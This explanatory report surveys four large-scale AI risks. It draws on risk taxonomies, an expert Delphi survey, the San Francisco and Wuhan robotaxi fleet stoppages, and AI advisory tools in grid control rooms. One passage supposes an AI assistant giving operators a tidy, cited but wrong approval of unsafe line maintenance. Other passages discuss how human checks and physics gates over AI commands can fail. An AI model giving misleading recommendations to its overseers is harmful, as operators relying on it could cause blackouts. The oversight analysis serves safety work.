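# Four separate risks of AI: infrastructure failure, lethal robots, social unrest and mass manipulation

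## Four kinds of harm and how they differ

Lists of large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often include four harms: AI can fail while running infrastructure that people depend on, kill as part of a weapon, help set off social unrest, and change the beliefs of whole populations. These harms have little in common besides the technology. A water supply failure and a riot, for example, have different causes, different victims and different people who could have prevented them, and a law that deals with one will do little about the other.

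Suppose a water company lets software decide how much chlorine to add to the supply. A sensor drifts, the software adds too little, and people fall ill. The plant is a safety-critical system, meaning its failure can directly kill or injure people or cut off an essential service. The controllers that open its valves and drive its pumps are operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment rather than handle office work such as email and billing. A bad sensor at one plant causes a local accident. If forty towns use the same software and it makes the same mistake in all of them, they have a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables many units at once because they share software, data or a support service. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic papers, lists 50 sources of large-scale risk, including the dominance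 of a few AI models and reliance on common platforms.

The obvious safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before the machine carries it out, but it protects less than it seems to. An operator who has watched the software get the dose right for two years will probably stop checking the numbers carefully. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly is called automation bias, and it can lead a plant's operators to approve actions without really deciding whether they are right.

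A weapon is designed to kill. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, an army launches a drone towards a stretch of road, and the drone's software recognises an armoured vehicle and steers the drone into it without anyone confirming the target. A missile that steers itself to a building is not autonomous in this sense if an officer chose the building, however sophisticated its steering. Nor is a system that proposes targets and waits for an officer's approval, though automation bias can affect the officer as much as the water operator.

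Unrest means collective disorder, from disruptive protest to riots and organised violence. Suppose a port replaces its crane drivers with AI-controlled cranes. The drivers block the gates, the police clear them away, and a week later someone burns down the control building. From an engineering standpoint, the AI worked correctly throughout. Milder forms of unrest are not always harmful, since a blockade can be how people who lose out get a hearing.

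Mass manipulation acts on people's beliefs. Suppose a government runs ten thousand chatbot accounts that pose as ordinary voters in a neighbouring country and talk to undecided people there for months before a referendum. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or intends, whether honestly or not. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. The fake accounts are manipulative even if every argument they make is sound, because they deceive people about who is speaking. A chatbot that openly sets out true facts about a tax is only persuading. An experiment that finds a shift in opinion has therefore found persuasion, but the shift alone cannot show whether the method was dishonest.

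### Five questions

Five questions bring out the differences, and they work for real incidents as well as invented ones.

1. What does the AI do? It may run equipment, pick a target, write a message or take over somebody's job. Sometimes the honest answer is "not much".
2. Does the harm travel through a machine or through people's minds and conduct? Bad water reaches the tap through a pump. A false rumour leads to violence only when somebody believes it and acts on it, so another person shares the blame, and it is much harder to show what the AI added.
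3. Does the harm come from error, from intent, or from the sum of many lawful acts? The water company made a mistake. The army meant to destroy the vehicle. At the port, nobody broke a law until the crowd reached the gates.
4. How fast does it happen, and can anyone undo it? A drone strike takes seconds and is final. Opinions may shift over months, and may shift back.
5. Who is placed to stop it? It could be an engineer, a commander, a platform or a parliament, and often it is not the person who gets hurt.

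Other writers have proposed similar lists. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want, and whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect. Chin pairs the possible answers with remedies, which is the main reason to ask these questions. Remedies for deliberate misuse include checking who the customers are and strengthening security around the model. Customer checks would not help with an accident caused by a drifting sensor, for example. For accidents, Chin lists better accountability and analysis of what caused past failures.

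Chin's example of an indirect effect is political instability that follows mass unemployment, which is the port story on a national scale. This indirectness probably explains why unrest is easily left off lists of AI risks. Most of the listed risks are things an AI system does or things a person does with one, while unrest tends to follow later as a consequence.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* concludes that society-wide risks usually build up over time, more like climate change than a sudden event. That seems right for damage to the labour market or to trust in the news, but it poorly describes forty water plants failing in the same week.

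### How existing classifications divide the ground

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* is the public page of the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere took the risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm, so it groups malware with lethal autonomous weapons and biological weapons.

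The heading is based on intent. In *The AI Risk Repository*, the paper that introduced the database, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) mostly treat autonomous weapons as a matter of purposeful decisions by the humans who control them. They acknowledge that these weapons can also cause unintended harm when they fail as other AI systems do, through lack of robustness or loss of control. A drone that destroys its intended target, an armoured vehicle, therefore belongs under weapons, but one that mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle arguably belongs under a different heading in a different domain.

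The same rule splits infrastructure failure across several subdomains. An attacker who uses AI to find the weak points of a power grid falls under weapons and cyberattacks. An AI grid controller that breaks down in unusual weather falls under "lack of capability or robustness", and an operator who trusts it too much falls under "overreliance and unsafe use". All three can cause the same kind of blackout. Manipulation is spread even more widely, across deliberate disinformation campaigns, targeted manipulation for personal gain, and persuasion as a dangerous capability of the AI itself. Two neighbouring subdomains cover false information that AI spreads by accident and the loss of a shared picture of reality.

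None of the 24 subdomains is social unrest itself. The nearest ones cover possible causes of it: the loss of shared reality, which Slattery and colleagues connect with weaker social bonds and more hostility towards opposing views; the use of disinformation to steer political behaviour; and inequality and job loss.

The repository has a separate scheme for causes, which records whether a human or an AI brings about the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. Slattery and colleagues coded 1,612 risks this way and classed 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They put the remaining 31% under "other" because the original document did not make the intent clear. The scheme has no separate value for harm that results from many lawful acts combined, as in the port case.

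The US Department of Homeland Security grouped the risks differently in its April 2024 guidance on AI for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) covered the guidance alongside a second report, on weapons of mass destruction. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, the guidance has three categories. The first is attacks using AI, including physical attacks with autonomous systems, self-directing malware, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). The second is attacks on AI systems, including tampering with an algorithm or its data and interrupting the service. The third is faults in design and implementation, such as poor maintenance, brittle systems, and too much or too little reliance on AI.

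This division is more useful to a utility than MIT's because it separates problems that different people handle. Security staff can guard against an attack on the dosing software, while engineers deal with a badly designed sensor check. But the department was sorting only threats to infrastructure, so its categories cover a drone when it hits a substation and a deceptive chatbot when it fools an employee. In Hogan Lovells' summary, none of the three categories includes unrest, even though a crowd, like a virus, can put a control building out of action. The department used the same categories later that year in a separate framework, which Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes as voluntary.

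*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which adopts the EU's legal definition of systemic risk, also has no category for social unrest. Its 13 categories include separate ones for warfare, security, information and democracy. Its description of warfare mentions nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so the drone has no obvious category either.

### What 272 experts expected

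In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks are the worst. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them.

The risks were the repository's 24 subdomains. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts qualified to judge each one. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario they make cost-effective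 efforts. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
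| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5% in either scenario.

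These numbers are startling partly because of how catastrophe was defined. A loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when pilot testing showed that some risks already do more damage than that every year. They also note that experts may have considered only one kind of harm. An expert who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been picturing a war, or malware that causes very large financial losses.

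The study's results can't be used to rank infrastructure failure, lethal weapons, unrest and manipulation against each other, because its categories divide the risks differently. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers autonomous drones, engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, with no separate figures for each. "Dangerous capabilities" includes both persuasion and weapons development, and Saeri and colleagues say that it overlaps in practice with the weapons category. Adding percentages wouldn't produce estimates for the four risks either, because the experts never judged the chance of several catastrophes together and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

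Unrest is not one of the 24 risks, but it appears on the scale the experts used to measure them. The scale gives "societal unrest" as an example of severe harm and "civil wars" as an example of catastrophic harm. Infrastructure collapse is also on the scale, which counts power loss in several cities as severe and in several countries as catastrophic.

The scale is also coarse in the range where most actual incidents fall. Harm is "substantial" at 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" from there up to a million deaths, so an air strike that kills 150 people gets the same grade as a war that kills 900,000.

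The percentages summarise what the experts believe. Peter Slattery, who worked on both the repository and the Delphi study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen". Specialists in a danger tend to give higher odds to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since a 20% estimate could count as agreeing with a 2% one.

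The comparison between the scenarios is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, and none rated whether any particular measure would work. The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is evidence that experts think the risk can be reduced, but it doesn't show which measures they think would reduce it.

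Expert judgement is better at showing where informed people agree, and the study offers some evidence of that kind on who is placed to stop a harm. The experts rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable across nearly all the risks. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts obligation, capability and causal influence as parts of responsibility, and the experts gave one rating for all three. A company whose model ends up inside a water plant may well have an obligation to make it safe, while the operator on shift is the person who can stop the pump.

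## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

The example of forty water plants with the same faulty software was hypothetical, but something similar has happened to robotaxis, or driverless taxis. In San Francisco in December 2025, large numbers of them stopped in the road in a single evening, and the same thing happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan three months later. In San Francisco, at least, the cars mostly behaved as their designers intended, stopping when they were unsure. One stopped car is a nuisance, but hundreds of them delayed an ambulance and got in the way of fire crews.

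### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, ran about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, the American rule under which drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes, though, the software sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the reply. The worker advises the car but doesn't steer it. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment.

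Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed those junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back to their depots because its own buildings were losing power. Around 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation began arriving much faster than usual, and the replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the jams. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service.

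Nine minutes before that, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle story, quotes the messages. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the reported locations had been clear since before 7 p.m., and apologised that nobody had told him.

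Waymo has a telephone line for first responders, but one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had knocked out the traffic lights.

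### How many cars stopped

SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, and KQED's report also put the number of cars above 1,500. This is almost certainly a misreading, since Waymo didn't have that many cars in the city. The number seems to come from Waymo's filing, which counts stops. These are the main figures and what each one measures:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that operated in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. |
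| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help |
| At least 63 | Cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed |

Each car stopped about twice on average. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and the remainder roughly matches the city's count of 63 retrievals. Waymo's spokesperson gave KQED slightly different figures, saying that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders moved two cars.

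The 7,000 crossings are Waymo's main evidence that its cars coped, and they are consistent with the city's account. A car that waited eight minutes for a reply and then crossed safely could count as both a stop and a crossing. If every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been about one long stop for every four or five crossings. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic human drivers, which would make the real rate lower, but it hasn't published the number of those stops.

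Waymo also hasn't published how long the cars blocked traffic, which matters more to an ambulance crew than the number of stops. Company representatives declined to give that figure at a city hearing in March 2026. Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential too, but released it in late January. San Francisco acknowledged in its own filing that its records don't give a comprehensive view of how the cars affected emergency response. It is also unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused, since human drivers faced the same dark traffic signals and police had to direct traffic at some junctions.

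### Why the human check failed

An example with invented numbers shows how the backlog formed. Suppose a company has 400 robotaxis in a city and ten remote workers to answer their requests. Each request takes 30 seconds, so the workers can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening, four requests arrive each minute, and a car rarely waits long.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car needs a confirmation about once every ten minutes, which makes 40 requests a minute. The workers still answer only 20, so the backlog grows by 20 every minute. If requests kept arriving at that rate, 600 would be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to send one would wait 30 minutes. Working slightly faster would slow the growth, but the queue would keep growing for as long as requests arrived faster than the workers answered them.

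In a real fleet the queue can't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. In this example the queue levels off when 200 cars, half the fleet, are stopped at junctions. The other 200 then send 20 requests a minute, which is the most the workers can handle, and each stopped car waits ten minutes.

For a single car, the check is a sensible precaution because it takes half a minute and might prevent a crash. It also works for a fleet as long as the cars need help at different times, such as when one car needs help with roadworks while the others drive normally. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its whole fleet, which KQED put at about 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which may well be enough on an ordinary day, but a blackout causes the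 same problem for every car at once.

This weakness in human oversight is different from automation bias. Even if the remote workers examined every request carefully, the cars would still have blocked the road while waiting.

The company in this example also has two possible remedies. It could keep ten more workers on standby, which would be just enough to keep up, but most of them would be idle on ordinary days. Or it could reduce the number of requests. If the cars had information about the blackout and needed a check at only a quarter of the crossings where they now need one, requests would fall to 10 a minute and the original ten workers could handle them.

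Neither remedy is enough if the cars can't reach the workers. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios reported that several experts suspected this had cut the cars off. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a loss of signal. Both may have happened, but extra staff would only help to handle more requests.

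### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan's police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, cites a video in which a traffic officer said that at least 100 of the cars had stopped. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

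Police said nobody was hurt. But there were reports of rear-end collisions, and some of the cars had stopped on elevated roads, according to *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* (김, 2026), a Korean analysis of the incident.

As in San Francisco, people had trouble getting help. One passenger saw a message on the screen saying that the driving system had a fault and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Ten minutes later nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent who blamed a network fault, and got out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays this account from another Chinese outlet. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), the system hung up each time another passenger pressed the emergency button, and the company's help line answered only after more than 20 calls.

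The police gave only a broad preliminary cause, "system failure". Chinese news reports have described a fault in the company's cloud system, meaning the central computers that the cars connect to. FintecDaily also cites an industry insider who thought that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check, and that the cars stopped as a precaution. Both explanations could be true, because losing contact with a central computer could have triggered the check. The fact that so many cars stopped at once suggests that they shared a fault or a service. But the problem could have been in a server, a network connection or a software update, and each would need a different repair.

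A city transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. In September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. It would also help to know how many of the company's cars in Wuhan kept driving and how they differed from the ones that stopped.

In April, China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles nationwide, according to unnamed sources cited in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Companies could not add cars, start new trials or expand to new cities. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was also suspended, while rival companies kept their existing services running. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the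 permit halt, though Reuters did report that the authorities had ordered local safety inspections.

Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, to calm Wuhan residents who feared that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work.

This time the halt lasted about three months. Officials finished an industry-wide safety review in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By early August people could order Apollo Go cars again in some outer districts of Wuhan. The review may have fixed the fault, but other companies and cities can't easily learn from it without a public explanation.

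### When stopping is dangerous

A machine enters a fallback state when it cannot continue normally, for example by stopping or handing control to a person. Stopping is the obvious choice for a robotaxi because a stationary car won't run anyone over and other drivers can usually get round it.

That reasoning assumes that the other cars keep moving. When a hundred stop together, they block junctions and lanes, and the tow trucks sent to remove them have to get through the same traffic. A car stopped at the kerb does little harm, but one stopped on an elevated road strands its passengers and risks being hit from behind. Designers therefore need to ask whether the fallback state is safe when the whole fleet enters it at once, as well as when one car does. Guidance on using AI in the control rooms of power and water utilities deals with a similar question.

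San Francisco's blackout was a common-cause failure that began outside the cars. The cars still worked, but they all depended on working traffic lights, or on a remote worker when the lights were out. The backup arrangements also failed. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had slowed its answers on the first responder line, so dispatchers struggled to reach the company while its cars were in the way. The depots where the cars were supposed to go had lost power too.

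A fleet that depends on electricity and mobile networks is most likely to stop during a disaster, when ambulances and fire engines most need clear roads. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "just a shot across the bow" in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report. He argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake.

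A better fallback would move the car out of the way without human help. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. He thought the human check was the problem and that people should trust the cars more in an emergency.

He is probably right that the jams would have been smaller without the check. But the 7,000 crossings don't show that the cars would have been safe without it, because Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings a worker confirmed first. Its cars have also since driven on when they should have stopped. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after several had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction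 zone incidents*. In May it had paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Software that stops cars less readily will block fewer junctions, but it may also fail to stop them more often when it should.

### Waymo's defence and California's rules

Waymo apologised for the communication failures at the March hearing, but it says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries across all its driverless miles. These comparisons are Waymo's own, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crashes per million miles were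 falling.

This record is a strong argument for robotaxis in ordinary traffic, and the blackout does little to weaken it. But the record is largely irrelevant to fleet failures, because a car that stops in a junction for ten minutes doesn't add to the crash rate, even if it blocks an ambulance. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers on normal days and still be a hazard in an earthquake.

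According to its filing, Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can step in sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. It argued to the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

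California adopted new rules anyway. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, announced a package that includes several measures relevant to the blackout. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists them:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
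- Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Remote workers must meet standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report data on vehicles that become immobilised.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, or where and in what weather it operates, when public safety requires it.

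The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They are written specifically for driverless vehicles, whereas the EU's AI Act has a much broader category for road traffic.

The 30-second rule directly addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold. The two-minute rule would help with a single burning building, but it might not have done much in December, because a car can't follow an order to leave if it has no mobile signal or is stuck in traffic. The DMV's summary doesn't mention a minimum number of remote workers or a test of what happens when a whole fleet needs help at once.

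Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University who used to advise the US road safety regulator, had asked for companies to meet additional permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wanted federal rules requiring backup remote operations. The DMV could achieve part of this through its power to limit fleets, but it decides when to use that power, and companies don't have to prove anything when their fleets reach a set size.

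Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie then called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported. Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

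In November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars had driven into the same closed construction zone. A week later Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm because several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The blackout alerts that Waymo added after December respond to dark traffic signals, so they would not have helped much in a flood.

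## AI in the control rooms of power and water utilities

The people who run a power grid can't stop it while they work out what has gone wrong, because homes and hospitals keep drawing electricity. AI is now used in their control rooms, and in nearly all the uses on public record it advises a person. The most likely accident is therefore that an operator accepts an unsafe recommendation because it looks safe.

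### What operators do and where AI comes in

Operators in a grid control room have to keep electricity supply equal to demand from moment to moment, and keep every power line within its limits. They watch alarms, the weather and the flow on each line, and use forecasts and simulations to judge what could happen next. They then tell power stations to produce more or less, or switch lines in and out of service.

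Water utilities do something similar on a smaller scale. Small industrial computers read the pressure, water chemistry and tank levels, and run the pumps and valves automatically. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* compares these computers to a household thermostat. Staff watch the readings on a screen and send commands back. The US has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with only a few employees, so staff do much of this work remotely.

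Machine learning is well suited to forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes tools that improve the operator's forecasts and give its staff real-time recommendations. If a forecast overestimates tomorrow's wind, too few power stations will be ready, but operators will notice the error when the wind falls short, and they keep reserves for such days.

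Mistakes in sorting alarms are harder to notice. Operators can face 1,000 alarms an hour, according to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from NLR, a US national laboratory. NLR is developing an assistant called eGridGPT to help operators handle these alarms and to automate studies of what happens when equipment is out of service. A good sorter would put the alarm that matters at the top of the list, but if it ranked that alarm too low, the operator might never know.

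The most detailed public example is outage planning at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western US. An "outage" here means a power station or line is out of service, often for planned maintenance. CAISO receives more than 700 new outage requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built the AI system with CAISO.

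The system consists of several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (the technology behind chatbots) to carry out multi-step tasks. One agent checks the next day's requests overnight and flags anything unusual. Khuhro reports that this check covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change.

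Human reviewers see the evidence and make the decision, as CAISO intended from the beginning. During the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory. Staff tested the agents one at a time because such systems can make things up, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

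Khuhro's numbers mostly measure speed and volume. He doesn't report how often the system misses a dangerous outage, which matters more for safety. The 40 hours work out to roughly three and a half minutes per request. If the software flags 20 of 700 requests, reviewers will naturally spend their time on those 20 and may only glance at the other 680. The reviewers formally have the final say, but the software has in effect decided most requests. This kind of automation bias can affect even careful operators when they are busy.

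### Advice and direct control

Software has controlled grid and water equipment for decades. Protective devices, for example, automatically disconnect overloaded lines. But they follow fixed rules, which engineers can check in advance. Machine learning models are much harder to check this way, so it matters whether they only advise operators or also send commands to equipment.

There is little public evidence that AI systems send many commands to utility equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, places language models mainly in a utility's business offices, where they may work on data exported from the operational technology. Predictive models are used closer to the machinery, typically to look for early signs of equipment trouble. Some modern controllers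 run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state, so machine learning does control some equipment directly, but in narrow tasks.

Language-model agents for grid operation are still at an early stage, according to *Grid-Mind* (2026), a paper about a research assistant that studies new connections to the grid. Researchers have built agents that carry out actions, but test them on simulated grids. Utilities have good reasons not to publish everything about their control rooms, so some may have done more with these agents than the public record shows.

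### The single-failure rule

Grid operators plan so that the system can survive the sudden loss of any one component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a grid with N components must still work with one missing.

Suppose three equal lines carry 180 megawatts (MW) into a city, 60 MW each, and each line has a limit of 100 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, so the lights stay on and the grid meets the rule.

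Now a maintenance crew asks to take one line out of service. The remaining two would carry 90 MW each, below their 100 MW limit, but the grid must also be able to survive another failure while that line is out. If one of the two fails, all 180 MW moves to the other, protective equipment disconnects the overloaded line, and the city loses its supply.

*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) describes a grid simulator that disconnects a line when its current passes a threshold, after which the rest of the network may be unable to meet demand. On a larger grid, the power shifts to neighbouring lines and can overload them too, so a local fault can become a regional blackout.

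Under the rule, n equal lines with a limit of L each can carry at most (n − 1) × L. Three lines can carry 200 MW, but two can carry only 100 MW. To do the maintenance safely, operators would have to reduce the flow by 80 MW, perhaps by running a power station inside the city, or wait for a time of year when people use less electricity.

An AI assistant could easily get this wrong while sounding sensible. Suppose it recommends approval, reporting that the paperwork is complete, that operators approved the same work last spring, and that both remaining lines will stay within their limits. All three statements are true, but the city was using only 95 MW last spring. The assistant also checked only whether the lines would overload during the work, when it should have checked whether one would overload if the other failed. An operator reading a tidy, cited summary near the end of a shift could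 miss that too.

An independent physics calculation catches the mistake because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the summary is. The software models the grid during the maintenance, removes each remaining component in turn, and calculates where the power would go. Here it would show 180 MW on a line with a limit of 100 MW. On a real grid, the lines differ and power divides between them according to their electrical properties. This is too complex to work out mentally, but engineers have long had software for it.

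Some developers already divide the work this way. In Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* (unrelated to the similarly named *Grid-Mind*), language models coordinate and explain the analysis, while established engineering tools produce all the numbers. The laboratory reports consistently correct results with several language models, but it was evaluating its own system.

The calculation still needs accurate data and must test the right conditions. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a physics check that approves or blocks each command before it reaches a small simulated grid. The commands came from a random generator set to produce many unsafe ones, not from a real language model. With accurate data, the check let no unsafe command through. When the true line limits were 20% lower than the check assumed, it approved 30% of the unsafe commands. It also calculated only the state of the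 grid right after each command, not what would happen if another line then failed. It would therefore have approved the maintenance plan for the three lines, because 90 MW is within the limit.

### Tests on simulated grids

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four language models search for dangerous failures themselves. The models had to find the pairs of failures that would do the most damage, which is a harder problem than the single-failure rule poses.

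The simulated grid had 39 connection points and 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. Each model could run the physics calculation on only 80 pairs and then had to submit a list of the 20 worst. A computer can check all 1,035 pairs, but the limit imitates the problem on a large grid, where 10,000 lines make about 50 million pairs.

The researchers ran the test on eight versions of the grid, with different demand and generation. They also ran simple scripts with the same tools and the same limit. This is the average share of the 20 worst pairs that each method both checked and reported:

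| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs |
|---|---|
| Script that checks the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

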